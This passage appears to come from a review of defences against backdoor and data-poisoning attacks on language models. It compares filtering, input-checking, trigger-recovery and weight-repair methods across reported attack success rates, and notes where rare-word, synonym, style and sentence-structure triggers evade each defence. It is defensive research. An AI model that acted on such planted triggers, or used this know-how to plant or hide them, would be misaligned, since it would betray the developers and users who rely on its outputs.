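On OLID, the collection of offensive posts, hardly any of the backdoor remains for three of the four triggers. The raw success rates range from 32% to 77% across all four, but an unpoisoned BERT makes nearly as many errors on those three. The defence fails against synonym triggers, whose success rate is still 27 points above the unpoisoned model's error rate. On AG News, the same trigger leaves a gap of 19 points, which is easy to overlook because the raw rate is only 20%.

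The number of leftover examples doesn't explain these differences. SEEP left about 1,280 synonym examples in SST-2 and only about 150 in OLID, yet the remaining backdoor was much stronger in OLID. One possible reason is that an unpoisoned model already gets half of these OLID inputs wrong. Many of the others may be borderline cases, where a weak backdoor is enough to change the label.

The examples that SEEP misses also seem weaker than typical ones. When He and colleagues poisoned 1% of SST-2, about 670 synonym examples raised attack success to 83.9%, while the 1,280 synonym examples that SEEP missed produced only 29.4%. SEEP finds examples whose representations are close to those of the confident seeds, so it probably removes the ones with the clearest trigger and leaves the ones a model learns least from.

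### How robust is SEEP?

SEEP changed accuracy only slightly on unpoisoned datasets, by between −0.5 and +0.4 points. On QNLI, where accuracy fell most, using SEEP to filter out a synonym attack is worthwhile once the probability of an attack multiplied by the share of inputs containing the trigger exceeds 0.6%. The threshold for early stopping in Wan and colleagues' experiment was ten times as high.

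The filtering also protected other models. After filtering, synonym attacks on SST-2 succeeded 23.0% of the time against the smaller RoBERTa and 17–18% of the time against Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, two open models with about seven billion parameters each.

Replacing the score in the second step with the plain average of *p* let a few clean examples into the seeds, and the search then collected their neighbours. For synonym triggers, this raised the false-alarm rate from 5.7% to 46.3% on SST-2 and from 0.5% to 87.9% on QNLI. Using another standard density estimate in the stopping rule raised the synonym attack's success rate on SST-2 from 29.4% to 51.0%.

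He and colleagues also tested SEEP at a poisoning rate of 1%, but only with synonym triggers. Attack success fell from 83.9% to 26.3% on SST-2 and from 95.1% to 29.6% on QNLI. The corresponding rates for unpoisoned models are 22.4% and 13.4%. With the filter based on trusted data, attack success was 75.9% on SST-2 and 41.3% on QNLI.

The method should become less reliable when less than 1% of the training data is poisoned, because it always takes 1% of the dataset as seeds. In SST-2 that is about 670 examples. If an attacker has planted only 50, more than nine in ten seeds must be clean, and the search will spread mainly through clean data. A defender could choose fewer seeds, but would have to know roughly how much poison to expect. He and colleagues didn't test such small attacks, though Wallace and colleagues showed that they can succeed.

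### Selecting clean data instead of finding poison

A defender doesn't have to find every poisoned example if a smaller set of clean ones is enough to train a good classifier. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) take this approach in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*. They select a coreset, a small subset that can stand in for the full dataset, by choosing the examples the model stays uncertain about longest, since a model is usually very sure about text with a trigger.

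They measure uncertainty by entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over all the labels

With two labels, entropy is 0.69 when the model gives each a probability of 50% and 0.06 when it gives one of them 99%. The procedure for text has three stages:

1. **Warm-up:** The model trains on all the data for five epochs. The number of examples with above-average entropy sets the size of the coreset.
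2. **Selection:** Training continues for ten more epochs. After each one, the program trains the model towards less confident answers on the most uncertain examples, then adds every example's entropy to a running total. The examples with the highest totals form the coreset.
3. **Final training:** A fresh copy of the pretrained model trains on the coreset alone for ten epochs.

The method uses a running total because entropy fluctuates from epoch to epoch. In experiments on images, selecting by one epoch's entropy often let in many poisoned examples, while the total over all epochs kept nearly all of them out. Training the model to give less confident answers widens the gap between uncertain clean examples and poisoned ones. With two labels and the setting from the main experiments, this lowers the target probability for the given label from 100% to 55%.

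For text, Zhao and Wressnegger tested a rare-word trigger at a 5% poisoning rate on SST-2 and SST-5, which grades sentiment in five steps. They report that the method protected both sizes of BERT, with a slight loss of accuracy on SST-5. They also compared it with SEEP's published results on SST-2. Rare-word attacks succeeded 4.9% of the time with the coreset and 7.4% with SEEP, while sentence-structure attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time with the coreset and 10.0% with SEEP. Accuracy differed by at most 0.3 points. All four success rates are close to the error rates of an unpoisoned model, so neither method has a clear advantage.

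These tests leave out synonym triggers, which were the hardest for SEEP, and the text experiments only use poisoning rates of at least 5%. The method also needs 25 epochs, although the last ten use only part of the data. Zhao and Wressnegger found that the whole process took about as long as ordinary training for images, but a text classifier often needs only three epochs, so the method would add more time there.

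Entropy may have an advantage over loss because it does not depend on the label in the dataset. Suppose a model has learned the task but not the trigger, and gives a wrong-label example a 5% probability of having its false label. The loss is 3.0, as it might be for a hard example, but the entropy is only 0.20 because the model gives the true label a 95% probability. After the model has learned the trigger, it gives the false label a high probability and the entropy is low again. The entropy would be high only in the epochs between. Adding up entropy over many epochs could therefore expose wrong-label poison whether the model learns the trigger early or late, but no published experiment tests this on text.

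### Checking a batch on its own

Developers often collect data from several sources and may check each batch as it arrives. Training a test model on one batch alone can fail to reveal a backdoor that forms in the full dataset. Clarke and colleagues point out this possible weakness in auditing or filtering data in isolation.

Several of the filters above can similarly miss poisoned examples when the whole batch is poisoned. If every example contains the trigger and has the target label, the label's share is 100% both among examples with the trigger and in the whole batch. The difference in the *z* formula is then zero, so the trigger doesn't stand out. Filters based on loss or confidence also need clean examples for comparison. In the combined dataset, the same trigger would have a high score if it appeared often enough. A developer who vets each source separately should therefore also filter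 the combined dataset, and repeat this after adding a new source.

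## Can a backdoor be detected or removed once the model is trained?

A developer may suspect that a classifier already in use has a backdoor, perhaps because a supplier trained it or nobody kept the training data. The developer can still check each text before the classifier labels it, examine the model for signs of a backdoor, or change the weights so that the trigger stops working.

Researchers tested several of these methods only on backdoors planted in a pretrained model's weights. Those results may not hold for backdoors created by poisoned training data.

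### Deleting words that don't fit

ONION relies on the assumption that the trigger makes a text less fluent. It measures the text's perplexity with a small language model, then measures it again with each word deleted in turn. If a sentence has a perplexity of 300 and deleting one word lowers it to 80, that word is probably out of place, and ONION removes it before passing the sentence to the classifier. Chen and colleagues use the change in perplexity to score how suspicious the whole text is.

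ONION works when the trigger is a stray rare word. A trigger that is a natural sentence hardly changes the perplexity, as *RAP* (2021) points out, so ONION leaves it in. When the trigger is an unusual grammatical pattern or style, there is no single word to delete.

### Changing the text and watching the prediction

*Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes STRIP, a defence that makes several copies of a text, alters each one differently and measures the entropy of the model's predictions. It assumes that a trigger fixes the label whatever else the text contains, so unusually stable predictions suggest that a trigger is present. But the alterations can remove the trigger. If STRIP replaces 40% of the words, a one-word trigger disappears from about 40% of the copies, and the model treats those copies like clean text. Replacing fewer words would preserve the trigger in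 more copies, but predictions on clean text would also vary less, making clean and poisoned text harder to tell apart.

RAP adds a word instead of replacing any. The defender constructs a word that noticeably lowers the model's confidence on clean text. Adding it might lower confidence from 95% to 70% on an ordinary review, but only from 99.9% to 99% on a review with the trigger. RAP therefore depends on confidence falling less when the label comes from a backdoor than when it comes from ordinary evidence. In the original paper's sentiment tests, RAP missed fewer triggered texts than STRIP or ONION at the same false-alarm rate.

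Later results are much less favourable. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) poisoned 20% of BERT's training data on SST-2, AG News and HSOL, a collection of hateful and offensive posts. The table gives each trigger's attack success rate, averaged over the three datasets.

| Trigger | No defence | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 92.8% | 11.6% | 64.3% |
| Inserted sentence | 99.7% | 87.5% | 92.8% |
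| Bible style | 85.1% | 81.5% | 80.7% |
| Sentence structure | 95.5% | 93.8% | 97.4% |

ONION fails where its assumption predicts. RAP's failure is harder to explain, because nothing in its design requires the trigger to look odd.

### Masking words in few-shot models

Some classifiers need only a few labelled examples. To classify a film review, for example, the developer adds a phrase such as "the movie is ___", and the pretrained model fills in the blank with a word like "great" or "terrible". *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes MDP, a defence for such models. MDP hides random words in each text and flags the texts for which the model's output varies a lot.

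This seems to contradict STRIP, which flags texts whose predictions vary too little. Both patterns can occur with the same trigger. If a 16-word sentence contains a one-word trigger and MDP hides one word at a time, the prediction holds in 15 of the 16 versions and changes sharply in the other. A simplified form of the study's mathematical analysis gives the resulting variation, measured as a standard deviation:

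variation = gap × √(*n* − 1) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of words and the gap is the difference in the model's output with and without the trigger. A stronger backdoor has a larger gap, so an attacker who makes the backdoor more effective also raises the risk of detection. The formula also implies that a trigger is harder to detect in a longer text, because the variation is 24% of the gap for 16 words but only 7% for 230. The study's five datasets had average lengths of 10 to 24 words, so it did not test MDP on texts close to the length of a full film review.

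The next table shows the share of triggered SST-2 sentences that each method missed. The researchers set the thresholds to flag about 5% of clean training texts.

| Trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP | MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 87.4% | 9.3% | 64.3% | 1.8% |
| Inserted sentence | 72.6% | 26.7% | 37.5% | 3.5% |
| Combination of words | 87.6% | 32.6% | 51.3% | 0.0% |

The older methods were at a disadvantage because the defender had only 16 examples per class from which to choose replacement words and set thresholds. MDP uses those examples as reference points and checks whether masking changes which of them the text most resembles. A version of MDP that measured only the change in the model's confidence missed 24.9% of the rare-word texts.

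These backdoors were in the pretrained model's weights, and the developer changed only the prompt. MDP also relies on masking to remove the trigger. Masking one word would seldom remove a trigger that is a sentence structure or a style, and the study tested neither kind.

### Attention and gradients

*Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) presents X-GRAAD, a method that looks inside the classifier for a word with too much influence. It combines attention, which is the weight the model gives to a word while processing the others, with the gradient, which shows how strongly a small change to the word would affect the score of the predicted label.

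word's score = (attention − average attention) × (gradient / average gradient)

If the highest-scoring word in a text has a score above a threshold, the program inserts or replaces one or two characters in that word and classifies the altered text. For most models, Das and colleagues set the threshold so that the program alters about 5% of clean texts.

X-GRAAD was compared with older defences on BERT models trained on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned with rare-word triggers. One of these defences, PURE, removes suspicious attention components and then fine-tunes the model.

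| Attack success rate | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | 14.2% | 14.3% | 3.9% |
| RAP | 0.2% | 96.3% | 99.9% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 100.0% | 82.1% | 93.9% |
| PURE | 29.2% | 39.2% | 16.1% |
| X-GRAAD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As with earlier defences, attack success rates of zero suggest that X-GRAAD overcorrects, and a test with correct-label poisoning supports this. In that test, X-GRAAD cut attack success from 100% to 1.2%, and accuracy on triggered text rose to 91.0%. If both figures come from the same texts, most of the remaining errors must be texts whose correct label is the target label but which the model now labels as something else.

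X-GRAAD assumes that one word carries most of the trigger signal. This held even for short phrases. When the trigger was "James Bond", X-GRAAD reduced attack success from 83% to 2.2%, because the model had tied the backdoor mainly to "Bond". The method might also work when the poisoned examples never mention the trigger phrase, since the phrase still has to appear in the text that activates the backdoor. Nobody appears to have tested this. Das and colleagues also did not test triggers based on sentence structure or style, which spread the signal over many words.

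Results also vary by model. On DeBERTa, the rare-word attack on AG News still worked 48.5% of the time against X-GRAAD, compared with 3.9% against ONION. X-GRAAD was faster, though, taking 44 seconds on SST-2, compared with 124 for ONION and more than 1,000 for fine-tuning.

### Asking a language model to guess the trigger

A defender who recovers the trigger can train the classifier to ignore it. On images, a program can start from random noise and adjust it gradually until it flips the predictions. Text doesn't allow such small adjustments, because no word lies halfway between two others. BadLLM-TG has a large language model propose triggers instead:

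1. Train a classifier on the suspect data and record how much its confidence in each example varies. The most common label among the 5% of examples with the greatest variation is the suspected target label.
2. Give examples with that label to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a large chat model, and ask it for patterns that could be triggers.
3. Have the chat model add its proposed trigger to examples with other labels. Return the classifier's losses as feedback, so that the chat model can revise its guess.
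4. Add the recovered trigger to the whole training set without changing any labels, and continue training on both versions. Most examples then show the trigger alongside a true label.

This method requires the poisoned training set, so it suits a developer who trained the classifier but not one who only downloaded it. The table shows the results for BERT on SST-2.

| Trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success after |
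|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 91.5% | 91.1% | 14.8% |
| Inserted sentence | 91.6% | 88.2% | 0.9% |
| Bible style | 91.4% | 89.0% | 25.1% |
| Sentence structure | 90.6% | 70.3% | 14.4% |

BadLLM-TG reduced average attack success across all three datasets from 93.3% to 14.3%. MuScleLoRA, the training method described earlier, averaged about 30% in the same comparison, twice the upper limit that Wu and colleagues reported, and failed almost completely against two of the attacks on AG News. BadLLM-TG had no such failure, but it lowered accuracy by 20 points against the sentence-structure attack on SST-2, which would make most classifiers useless.

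Without the first step, the style attack on HSOL succeeded about 95% of the time instead of 11%. That step seems likely to fail when few examples are poisoned. In SST-2 with its fragments, the top 5% contains about 3,400 examples, so 50 poisoned ones could hardly determine which label is most common. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method works regardless of the poisoning rate, but the lowest rate they tested was 10%.

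### Internal features that backdoors share

Defenders would not need to recover a trigger if all backdoors left the same trace inside a model. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for such a trace in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into a long list of features, of which only a few are active at once.

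The researchers gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored copy, and noted which features changed most. They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B: one made the model give harmful answers, one made it insert a fixed message, and one made it refuse to work without a password. Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the three backdoors.

They then tested those features on held-out backdoors, including one that made the model misclassify SST-2 sentences. Suppressing a single feature reduced that attack's success by 96%, and strengthening another made the model misclassify 89% of sentences without a trigger. The features therefore help cause the behaviour. They carried over less well to a sentiment backdoor that the researchers had written directly into the weights, where suppressing the best feature reduced attack success by only 42%.

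Detection worked less well. A detector trained on one backdoor and applied unchanged to the others scored between about 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. The score is the probability that the detector rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that scores 0.81 still misranks nearly one pair in five.

The same features worked better as a limit on training. When Mahmoud and colleagues blocked fine-tuning from using them, the success rate of the sentiment attack on Qwen3-8B fell from 100% to 8.6%. A defender would need a clean base model, a sparse autoencoder for that model, and some known backdoors for finding the features. The researchers did not test attackers who try to avoid the shared features.

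### Restoring clean weights

A developer who fine-tuned a clean copy of BERT on poisoned data usually still has access to the clean original. Two repair methods by Zhiyuan Zhang and colleagues use it. Fine-mixing (2022) combines the suspect classifier's weights with the clean pretrained ones, then fine-tunes the mixture on a small set of clean examples. The mixing weakens everything the classifier learned, including the backdoor, and the clean examples restore only the task. Fine-purifying (2023) estimates which parameters the poison affected, resets only those to their pretrained values, and then fine-tunes in the same way.

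Both methods suit data poisoning better than downloaded models that have been tampered with, because the victim of a tampered download may have no clean original. Das and colleagues assume that the defender has no clean original, and they leave both methods out of their comparison. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also leaves them out, so neither study shows how the two methods compare with the newer defences.

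### Patronus and doctored pretrained models

Patronus defends against backdoors planted in pretrained weights. In the attacks used in its experiments, each trigger moves any text to a fixed point in the model's internal representation, so that the backdoor survives fine-tuning on many tasks. Patronus searches the vocabulary for words with this effect and uses gradients to estimate which substitution would improve each guess.

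Patronus then checks each candidate with two measures of similarity, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. In a backdoored BERT, a text with a trigger added had a similarity of only 0.08 to the original text, while different texts with the trigger had a similarity of 0.99 to one another. In a clean BERT, these figures were 0.97 and 0.65. Patronus accepts a candidate if the first figure is below 0.4 and the second is above 0.9.

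The search found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 15 clean ones. To repair a model, the defender adds the recovered triggers to clean examples, keeps the correct labels, and fine-tunes the model on them. Only about half of the words Patronus flagged were real triggers, but the repair still worked. The table shows the results for one of the attacks, on BERT fine-tuned for SST-2.

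| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 100.0% |
| ONION | 78.9% | 61.2% |
| Resetting final layers | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Pruning inactive neurons | 91.3% | 48.0% |
| X-GRAAD | 90.9% | 89.6% |
| Patronus | 92.1% | 7.7% |
| Unpoisoned model | 92.7% | 8.0% |

X-GRAAD's 89.6% is far above the zeros in its own paper. The location of the backdoor can't fully explain the difference, because Das and colleagues also tested one attack on pretrained weights and measured 0.3%. The number of triggers in each text may matter. Zhao and colleagues inserted trigger words three times into each text when planting their backdoors. If their test texts also contained several copies, altering one word would have left the others intact.

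These results provide little evidence about poisoned fine-tuning data, because the pretrained model is then clean and searching it would find nothing. A defender could run the search on the finished classifier, but a backdoor that only has to change one label may not pull all triggered texts so close together. Patronus also searches for words. Zhao and colleagues only discuss style triggers, and suggest catching them with a separate check because rewritten texts resemble one another unusually closely.

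### How the choice of test affects reported success

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most relied on easy tests. Over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of small images. Few tested attacks in which the poisoned examples are correctly labelled, only about 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence, and about 5% reported running time.

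The researchers then ran more than 3,000 experiments on images with five attacks, using each defence's default settings. They chose the defaults because a defender facing an unknown attack has no basis for tuning, though they acknowledge that this probably understates how well some defences can work. Performance on one dataset was a poor guide to performance on another. For example, PDB kept accuracy near 99% and attack success below 10% on MNIST, but failed on ImageNet. Metasift did well on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, it reduced accuracy to about 13% even without an attack.

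Results also depended on the poisoning rate. As it rose from 0.5% to 20% on CIFAR-100, attack success against Metasift rose from 8% to 68%, and accuracy with Anti-Backdoor Learning, the isolation method described earlier, fell from 70% to 18%. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences, so results from a single run can be unreliable.

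The review's experiments cover only images, but results for text defences vary similarly. In tests by Das and colleagues, ONION limited the rare-word attack on SST-2 to a 14.2% success rate with BERT, but the attack still succeeded every time with RoBERTa. BERT's accuracy on SST-2 with ONION was 92% to 93% in those tests, but Zhao and colleagues measured 79%. Das and colleagues report that the rare-word attack on BERT and SST-2 succeeded 0.2% of the time against RAP, while Zhang and colleagues report 74%. Zhang and colleagues used twice the poisoning rate, but neither study shows that this caused the difference.

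Settings can also favour a defence in ways a real defender couldn't copy. The MDP study searched for the best settings for every method it compared. Das and colleagues used a much lower threshold for one model, ALBERT, which makes X-GRAAD alter about 35% of clean texts instead of 5%. Against a word-substitution attack, ALBERT's accuracy on SST-2 was then 81.5%, compared with 92.4% under ONION, and the attack still worked 20% of the time.

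The text experiments by Das et al. and Zhang et al. also used high poisoning rates, at least 10% of the training data. That is more than a hundred times the share in Wallace et al.'s attack with 50 poison examples. A backdoor trained on so little poison may affect the model's attention and confidence less, which would make it harder for these methods to detect.
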